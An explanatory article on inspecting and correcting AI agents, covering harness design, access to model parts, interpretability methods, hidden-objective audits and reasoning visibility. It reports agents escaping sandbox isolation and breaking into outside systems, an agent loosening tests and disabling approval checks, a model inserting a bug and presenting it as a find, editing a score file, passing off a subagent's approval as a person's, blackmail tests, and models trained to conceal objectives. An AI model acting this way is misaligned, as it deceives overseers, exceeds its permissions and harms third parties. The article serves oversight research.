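# Inspecting and correcting autonomous AI agents: what operators can do and what transparency it requires

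## What is an AI agent made of, and who can see or change each part?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. On its own, a language model only takes in text and computes what text should follow. An agent can also search a database, edit files, send email or run programs, because ordinary software around the model carries out the actions specified in its output. Businesses use agents for customer service, programming, recruitment and bookkeeping. When an agent does something wrong, the business that runs it needs to find out what happened and why, stop the agent, and change it so the fault does not recur. How much of this the business can do depends on which part of the agent caused the fault and who holds that part.

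### One task through the loop

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the common uses of agents, with the software extracting figures from a PDF, comparing them with the purchase order, and routing the invoice for approval and payment. In this example, an invoice is for €1,240, the order was for €1,140, and the agent's job is to email the supplier about the difference.

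A program outside the model, the *harness*, assembles the input: the wholesaler's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), a description of each tool the model may request, notes from earlier runs (the *memory*), and the new task with the text of the invoice. The model then writes some reasoning text, its *chain of thought*, and a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the call names the order database and gives the order number. This doesn't yet run the query, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a technical guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The harness reads the arguments, runs the query, and sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages and the result. The model then outputs a second tool call containing the text of an email, which the harness sends. The loop ends when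 the model outputs no tool call or the run reaches a limit.

The model receives a tool's description and results, but never the tool's code. If a bug in the query returns another supplier's order, the model can write a sensible email based on a wrong figure. Because each request repeats the earlier text, a harness that stores its requests also stores nearly all the text the model worked from.

Writers define the harness differently. Anthropic's 2026 post on trustworthy agents divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as part of the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes the model's weights and the files or websites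 the agent works on, and divides the rest into eight functions: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and records, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. A broad definition is more useful for tracing faults, since a fault can enter at any of these points.

The *weights* are the numbers a model acquired in training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The model computes another set of numbers, its *activations*, from each input.

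An agent's successes and failures depend on both the model and the harness, and the same weights can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The exact ratio means little because those scores represent one task and six tasks, but an older comparison also found a large difference. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in the CORE-Bench benchmark with a harness built for them and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

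The difference between asking a model to follow a rule and enforcing that rule matters most for permissions. Anthropic gives the example of a harness that tells the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. If that rule is a sentence in the system prompt, it is just more input, and the model may or may not comply. Gertler and colleagues write that written guidance is not an enforced rule, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Anthropic's own products let users choose whether each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. The wholesaler could likewise write "ask before accepting a higher price" in the prompt, or it could build the email tool so that no email is sent until a clerk approves it.

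A *sandbox* is a separate control that limits the files, networks and programs the agent's code can reach. Gertler and colleagues note that an agent can still delete the wrong records inside an intact sandbox. An approval rule, in turn, cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

### Who can read and change each part

The *developer* trains the model and holds its weights. The *operator*, here the wholesaler, configures and runs the agent. The *user*, such as the clerk in accounts, gives it work. An *auditor*, who may be a regulator, a hired firm or an academic, checks the agent from outside. EU law divides the roles slightly differently. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately. Each has a provider, and the system also has a "deployer" who uses it. The deployer corresponds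 to the operator, and one company may hold several of these roles.

With a *closed* model, the operator sends requests to the developer's servers and gets text back. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the weights and the operator can run its own copy. The table covers the usual case, in which the operator has its own harness and runs any open-weight model it uses on its own machines. Contracts can expand or restrict the access shown in many of the entries.

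| Part | Developer | Operator | User | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations, closed model | Reads and changes | Neither | Neither | Neither, unless the developer grants access |
| Weights and activations, open-weight model | Reads and changes its own copy, not the operator's | Reads and changes its copy | Neither, unless the user downloads a copy | Reads and changes a downloaded copy; needs the operator's help if the operator has altered the weights |
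| Reasoning text, closed model | Reads in full | Reads the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the product | Reads what the product displays | Reads what the developer or operator hands over |
| Reasoning text, open-weight model | Neither | Reads in full | Reads what the product displays | Reads what the operator hands over |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Receives them with requests to a closed model; otherwise neither | Reads and changes | Normally neither | Reads what the operator hands over |
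| Harness code and tool code | Neither, except for tools on the developer's servers | Reads and changes, except for those tools | Normally neither | Reads code that is public or that the operator hands over |
| Memory | Receives the notes that the harness sends to a closed model; otherwise neither | Reads and changes | Sometimes reads or changes entries through settings | Reads what the operator hands over |
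| Permissions and sandbox | Normally neither | Reads and changes | Chooses within the operator's limits | Reads what the operator hands over |

Open weights let the operator and the auditor inspect more, but the model's developer sees less. The developer of a closed model receives the prompt, tool descriptions and tool results in the requests sent to the model. The developer of an open-weight model receives none of these and may never learn that an agent built on its model has failed.

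Many operators can see less than the table indicates, because they rent the harness as well as the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Of the 30, 23 were fully closed products and 7 had a published framework or harness. Ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces.

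In one of their cases, HubSpot's Breeze, control is split among three parties. A business fills in fields in a prompt template, HubSpot supplies the orchestration, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use the agent, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, expects institutions with few engineers to depend most on hosted systems like this, which are hard to inspect, modify or replace.

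An operator that runs its own harness may still leave some steps to the developer. For example, Anthropic runs web search and certain code-execution tools on its own servers, where the model can make several rounds of tool calls before the operator receives anything. The operator then gets a record of the calls and their results, but could not check each call before it ran.

### Two senses of "operating mechanism"

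Someone who asks how an agent works may be asking about the prompt, harness code, tools and permissions around the model. This material is text that anyone with access can read. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built an auditing framework on an open-source harness so that researchers can see the complete input before each call to the model, and points out that they can inspect the harness even when the model is closed.

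A problem caused by the system prompt can be easy to understand once someone finds the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites xAI's explanation that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Anyone with both the old and new prompts could have seen the change by comparing them.

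The request may instead concern the computation inside the model, which nobody wrote. Training adjusts an enormous number of weights until the model's outputs score well, and the resulting numbers come with no explanation of what they do. In the first two rows of the table, "reads" therefore implies less understanding than it does further down. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had full access to a small open-weight model acting as a web agent, and studied a single fault in which the model called for actions that were not available on the page. They could predict the fault from the activations much better than chance before the model had written a word, but they describe the result as only a partial explanation of why the fault occurred.

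Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had made all the changes itself. The company could say only that several of the changes, each apparently beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

The two layers also affect each other. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs using its own published tool descriptions for jobs such as running commands and editing files. It reports that the model calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. An engineer who replaces one with the other may therefore change the agent's behaviour, even though the change looks harmless in the code.

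Agents can edit the readable layer as well. Gertler and colleagues imagine a coding agent that first loosens a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Any one of these edits may not show the full loss of control. An operator who read the settings on Monday would need a record of each later change to know which settings were in force on Thursday.

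### What it did, why, and whether it will do it again

Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails the supplier to accept the €1,240 without querying it. The operator can find out what the agent did from the *transcript*, the stored record of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results, and can check it against the mail server's and database's own logs. This does not require looking inside the model, so a closed model is not a major obstacle.

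It is harder to establish why the agent did so, because the possible causes lie in different parts. The database may have returned the wrong order. The PDF may have contained text that the agent followed as an instruction, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The system prompt may have put too much weight on good relations with suppliers, or training may have left the model with a tendency to agree. Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into system factors (training, prompt, harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors (breakdowns in how the agent handles information and carries out the task). They then match these causes to the evidence needed to test for them: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools.

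*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes a method for answering the same question. The method scores how much each earlier step of a run contributed to a chosen action, then scores each sentence within the important steps in the same way. If one line of the invoice scored high, the wholesaler would know where to look, but the score would not describe the computation that led from that line to the email.

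Experiments on an agent's inputs can also establish causes, without access to its weights. Hagar gave six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, held the search results fixed, and varied only the memory notes about the user. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. This is good evidence that such notes change what agents cite on average, but it cannot prove that a note caused a particular citation.

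Judging whether the agent will repeat the fault requires estimating how often it occurs. A model's output varies between runs on identical input, so Hagar treats a single run as one draw from a distribution and repeats each condition. A few repeats can easily miss a rare fault. If the fault occurs independently in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing none in twenty runs is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three, and it takes roughly 150 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The tests also have to resemble the agent's actual work. The developer of a closed model may change the model without changing its name, in which case the old results describe a different model.

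Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The wholesaler could learn exactly which sentence in the invoice triggered the email and still have no reliable way to make the model ignore such sentences. The wholesaler could also require a clerk to approve every email that accepts a higher price before it is sent, which would prevent most repeats without revealing the cause.

Most operators do not have access to the weights. An AI laboratory that runs its own agents is also their developer, so its incidents show what an operator can do with access to every part of the agent. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outage in the software that the agents were misusing had already led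 to a security investigation, but OpenAI did not grasp the scale of the activity. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company has since conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Much of what happened came out afterwards, partly through METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research did the investigation on terms that OpenAI set. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that those terms limited them to one week of the two months of activity.

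The case is more informative about reconstructing agents' behaviour afterwards than about detecting it, because OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Even so, for two months OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing, although it held the weights, the harness and the logs throughout.

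## What can be learned from a model's internal computation?

Anyone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes in producing an action. Interpretability research tries to explain behaviour from those numbers, and its *mechanistic* branch looks for the internal steps that lead from an input to an output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that branch to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and they find it unclear whether present methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

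An operator such as the wholesaler would use these methods to answer two more specific questions: why its agent accepted the price of €1,240, and whether the next run is heading toward the same decision.

### How researchers read and alter activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vector passes through a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a *feed-forward network* transforms the result and adds its own output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, and most of their methods read or change it partway through the layers.

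The simplest method is the *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose the wholesaler ran an open-weight model and a clerk had marked several hundred old runs according to whether the agent wrongly accepted a higher price. An engineer would record the activations *h* at the same point in each run and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the formula

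p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

gives values near 1 for the bad runs and near 0 for the good ones. The term w·h is a weighted sum: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and a constant of −0.2, the total is 0.6 and the formula turns it into a probability of about 0.65. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations.

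Probes take little compute, but each measures only the property someone chose to label. Because probes detect correlations, they may recover information that is in the activations but that the model never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary:

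h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each *d* is a direction and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all the *f* values at zero. One such autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 131,072 directions and uses 64 of them for each token. Researchers hope that each direction, or *feature*, stands for a single concept. They work out which concept afterwards, usually by reading the passages where the feature is most active. Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

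To find out whether part of a model causes an output, researchers have to intervene on it. One method, *activation patching*, uses three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model the normal input and saves its activations. In the second, the researcher corrupts part of the input, for instance by adding random noise, so that the model's answer changes. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If the original answer returns, that activation carries information the answer depends on. In a simpler version, the researcher replaces one subject with another, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". The model's answer then changes from Paris to Rome, which makes it fairly easy to trace where the location comes from.

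*Steering* replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from the average difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If adding it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect, though it may have other effects too.

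Other methods turn activations into words. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step directly to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to produce a ranked list of tokens. More elaborate methods train a model to answer questions about an activation or describe it in sentences. These can express relationships that a list of single tokens cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they require far more resources and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

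### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal and colleagues tried nearly all of these methods on their web agent, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the harness gave the model the task, a summary of the page, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters to choose only from that list. The model then wrote one short sentence of reasoning and an action. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Over 300 episodes the agent took 2,071 actions and invented 32.6% of them.

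Ordinary software can catch this fault without interpretability, by comparing each action with the list. The study investigated why the agent acted this way.

The researchers trained probes at each of the model's 28 layers and at three points in the text. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written its sentence of reasoning, the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80 on actions from episodes it had not seen. This means that if one invented action and one valid action are picked at random, the probe gives the invented one the higher score 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. An operator can't tell from the AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the score chosen to trigger an alarm.

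Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model is committed to an invented action before it starts to write. Their probe result also fits a weaker explanation. Some combinations of task and page make an invented action more likely, such as a task that calls for a search on a page with no search box. A probe could score well by detecting those combinations rather than any commitment to an action.

Steering is a better test, since it changes the activations and measures the effect. The researchers used the probe's weights to define a direction towards valid actions, then added it to the activations at several strengths. Steering worked best at layer 17, just before the model specified which page element to use. The table gives the share of invented actions that became valid ("fixed") and the share of valid actions that became invented ("broken"). The last column shows the results of the same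 test after a small change to the prompt, described below.

| Steering strength (α) | Original format: fixed / broken | Changed format: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% / 0.0% | 19.4% / 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% / 3.1% | 41.9% / 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% / 7.0% | 58.1% / 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% / 30.2% | not reported |
| 80 | 0.0% / 96.9% | not reported |

At a strength of 40, steering would cut the agent's rate of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. But if the agent invented fewer than about 8% of its actions, steering would break more actions than it fixed. An action counts as fixed if it exists on the page, though it may still be the wrong link to click. The percentages match a sample of only 41 invented actions, of which steering fixed 35, so the true share it fixes could plausibly be anywhere between about 72% and 93%.

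The same approach was much less effective at the end of the prompt, where it fixed at most 41.5% of invented actions and broke 10.8% of valid ones. So the fault can be predicted this early, but the activations that predict it there give weaker control over it.

The researchers then changed the prompt's list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, keeping the tasks and page elements the same. The probe became substantially less accurate, and the best steering result fell from 85.4% to 58.1%. The direction therefore depended partly on the layout of the prompt. Operators often change such layouts when they update a harness, so a probe or steering vector that worked before an update could lose much of its effect without the operator noticing.

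### Why the cause was hard to locate

Finding a direction that influences the fault does not identify the parts of the model that produce it. Earlier research had traced some false statements by language models to feed-forward networks overwhelming the attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues looked for the same pattern. They amplified each feed-forward network tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to individual attention heads. Most changes had little effect, and when one did cause an invalid action, the output often looked nothing like the original fault. The unaltered agent tended to invent plausible elements, such as a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", whereas the altered one could produce strings of meaningless characters.

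Changing several components together helped only slightly. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. If only a few components were responsible for the invented actions, a targeted change to them should have done far better. The computation seems to be spread over many components that each contribute a little, and methods that test components one by one are badly suited to finding it.

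Patching gave a clearer result for the input. In cases where the model invented an element beginning with "Search", the researchers added noise to different parts of the prompt. Noise in the list of actions cut the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, while noise in the task description left it at 0.672. Restoring the clean activations after corrupting the list recovered up to 0.36 of that probability. The list evidently influenced the choice, but the test could not show which of its many entries mattered or what about them misled the model.

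The model also did not rely on the same input each time. When it chose a valid action, corrupting the list changed its choice only if the element appeared nowhere else. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could take the name from its own history.

An agent's inputs also change after every action, which undermines patching. Patching requires two runs that differ in one known respect, like the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen and running it again. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words, so activations from one run no longer had a proper counterpart in the other.

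The sparse autoencoder helped little because the ten features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly corresponded to tokens unrelated to the fault. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary text, lacked features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal.

The logit lens came closest to explaining the invented actions. Before an invented action, the later layers settled on generic words for website controls, such as "Search", "Find", "Enter" and "Explore", whereas before a valid action they settled on the tokens of an element that was on the page. This suggests that the model fixed on a typical way of using a website and failed to check it against the page. This describes the fault but doesn't explain why the same model checked successfully in two thirds of its actions.

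### Searching for a planted objective

The web-agent study began with a known fault, but an auditor may not know whether anything is wrong with a model. Researchers have studied that situation by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the systems that score AI answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, each with either black-box access (queries only) or white-box access (which includes the model's internals), then looked for this hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much white-box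 access helps, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One copy favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, one flattered its users, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

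The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another model judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
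|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated raw-text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling of replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Raw-text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant. Sampling user messages makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. In each case, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these techniques were no better than chat.

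The five white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models. Together they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

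Some individual cases were more encouraging. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in sentences, but in 15 with automated prefilling, which doesn't use activations.

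Sheshadri and colleagues found that good evidence often did not lead to the right answer. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed directly relevant features, about input and output formats in programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Finding the right hypothesis among everything that might be wrong with a model is much harder than checking it, which is easy once someone has proposed it. A long list of active features does not identify it.

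These results come from a fairly weak investigator and a single base model, and better investigators may get better results with the same tools. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave a small, recognisable trace in the activations. This makes it more surprising that the white-box tools did not perform best.

### Reading concepts that the model does not write

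Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in July 2026, propose a better way to turn activations into words. Their *Jacobian lens* corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same way as the last layer. The new lens measures how the two are related. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the final vectors at that token and every later one:

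J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Each layer has one matrix, J, averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual final step yields a ranked list of tokens. Averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to write from what it happens to do in one prompt. Each layer's matrix is calculated only once, so reading an activation takes little compute.

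The researchers also argue that the directions this lens picks out form a small set of concepts that the model can report and use for reasoning, while much more of its processing cannot be reported. They compare this set to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that a few pieces of information at a time become available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

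Their evidence comes mainly from interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also measured a direction for each concept by an independent method and split it into the part the lens could read and the rest. The readable part was only 6–7% of the total variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, at least for simple questions with one-word answers.

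The lens is most interesting to investigators when it shows something missing from an agent's transcript. Gurnee and colleagues took several such cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models. The *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, discusses a run in which an auditing agent gave the model fabricated news about Anthropic as search results. The model ignored the news and reported other results it had made up. Within the fabricated news, the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the passage as a prompt injection.

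Four further cases come from the audit that preceded the 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word connected with deception. In another, the model had to improve a program's performance score and edited the file containing the score, while "manipulation" appeared in the lens. In a third, the model had a subordinate agent approve an action and treated the approval as a person's. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the message.

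The transcripts already showed the edited file and the false approval. The lens added some evidence that the model represented these acts as deceptive, which would make an innocent mistake less likely. But these are selected cases, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often "fake" or "fraud" would appear in harmless runs.

In an experiment on blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A model may therefore behave well in an artificial test partly because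 it recognises the test, and an operator who relied on that result would underestimate the chance of blackmail in real use.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model from the 2025 hidden-objective experiment. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the objective. Neither word appeared when the researchers used the logit lens. The result is promising, but the researchers already knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the two words in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and the investigator in *AuditBench* often failed at this step.

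Another test involved a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training had made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. On ordinary requests for code, such as a function to validate credit card numbers, the lens still gave "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" as the model began its reply. Safety training had weakened this signal without removing it. A developer could compare the lens's output before and after a correction, and treat any remaining signal as a warning that good behaviour in chat might not carry over to agents.

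The lens is limited for such uses because it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not show how those concepts are related. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings. More seriously, well-practised computations can bypass the directions that the lens reads, so a harmful habit that training had made automatic might go undetected. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these directions would be enough to detect misbehaviour.

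Several outside experts commented on the work by invitation. Contributors to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired much of the research. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant inside models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

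### How useful is a partial explanation?

Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" programme, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks. The pragmatic programme can succeed even if the ambitious one fails. Aghzal and colleagues did not find the mechanism behind the invented actions, but a probe like theirs could still flag steps for a harness to check again. The Jacobian lens could likewise pick out transcripts for a person to read, a use that does not require it to be right every time.

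An incomplete explanation becomes dangerous when someone treats it as complete, and Barez and colleagues count false confidence among the risks of the field. In the first steering test, the engineers of the web agent fixed 85% of faults with a single direction. If they had stopped there, they could easily have believed that this direction was the model's representation of an invented action. Only the test with a different prompt format showed that the direction also reflected the prompt's layout.

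That case also shows that several explanations can fit the same data. A direction for "invented action" and a direction for "invented action in this format" fit equally well until someone varies the format. The same problem arises in the mathematics of the Jacobian lens, which has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so many different combinations of directions can produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose among these by assuming that the activation combines no more than about 25 directions, which is reasonable but not certain.

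Experiments can narrow the choice, but researchers rarely have a correct answer to check the result against. In the web-agent study, there was no record of which part of the input the model had used. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by planting the behaviour, so researchers know what the model is disposed to do, though not how it computes it. Aghzal and colleagues report that no benchmark exists for mechanistic explanations of agents. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging such explanations, which suggests that the field is far from agreeing on what a good one must achieve.

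These methods differ greatly in how much computing power they need. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot, whereas Aghzal and colleagues ran their whole study on one graphics processor. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens alongside *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary of the research. An operator with an open-weight model will probably find examples of the fault scarcer than computing power. The web-agent probe was trained on 1,433 actions, and about 470 of those were invented if the overall rate held in that sample. An operator whose agent went wrong in 2% of its actions would need to collect and label more than 23,000 actions to find 470 faulty ones.

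## Does an agent's own reasoning show why it acted?

An operator can read an agent's chain of thought without labelled examples or access to the weights. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote, just before it accepted the price of €1,240, that the purchase order was probably out of date. Before relying on this apparent explanation for the email, the operator needs to know whether the text is the model's own reasoning or another model's version of it, and whether the stated reason actually led to the email.

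### Which text is the operator reading?

The *raw chain of thought* is the model's reasoning text, which it uses as input when it generates the tool call. A *reasoning summary* is a condensed version, which a different model may write. If a clerk asks the agent the next day why it accepted the price, its answer is an *after-the-fact explanation*, generated as new text. The summary and the explanation cannot have influenced the email, because the model had not seen either when it wrote the tool call.

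Operators of the main closed models generally don't receive the raw text of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for companies whose software sends requests to Claude, no setting returns it. Operators can get at most a summary written by a different model, and on Claude 5 and later models the summary is off by default. With the summary off, the operator receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the harness must send back with later requests but cannot read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

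OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes much the same arrangement. The operator can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning and can ask for a summary, though OpenAI may first require the organisation to be verified. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step likewise has an encrypted signature and an optional summary. Google also says in a guide for app developers that its testing tools let them view the "full thinking process". It's unclear whether this means the raw text, since VentureBeat reported an outcry among developers when Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries.

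With open-weight models, the operator has the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's hosted models don't provide. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that developers have reasons to withhold the reasoning text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. In one report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with it.

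Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an operator without the raw reasoning cannot check. If the wholesaler's summary doesn't mention a suspicious line in the invoice, either the model never wrote about that line or the summariser left it out. Claude can also skip reasoning when a request seems simple, which leaves nothing to summarise.

An agent asked to explain an action afterward may no longer have the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's interface can preserve reasoning through a series of tool calls, but its guide shows a conversation in which the reasoning from each exchange is gone by the next. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can only infer why it acted from the transcript, as an outside reader would. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply.

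### Testing reasoning with a planted hint

Reasoning is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have no full account of that computation, so they test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning changes to match.

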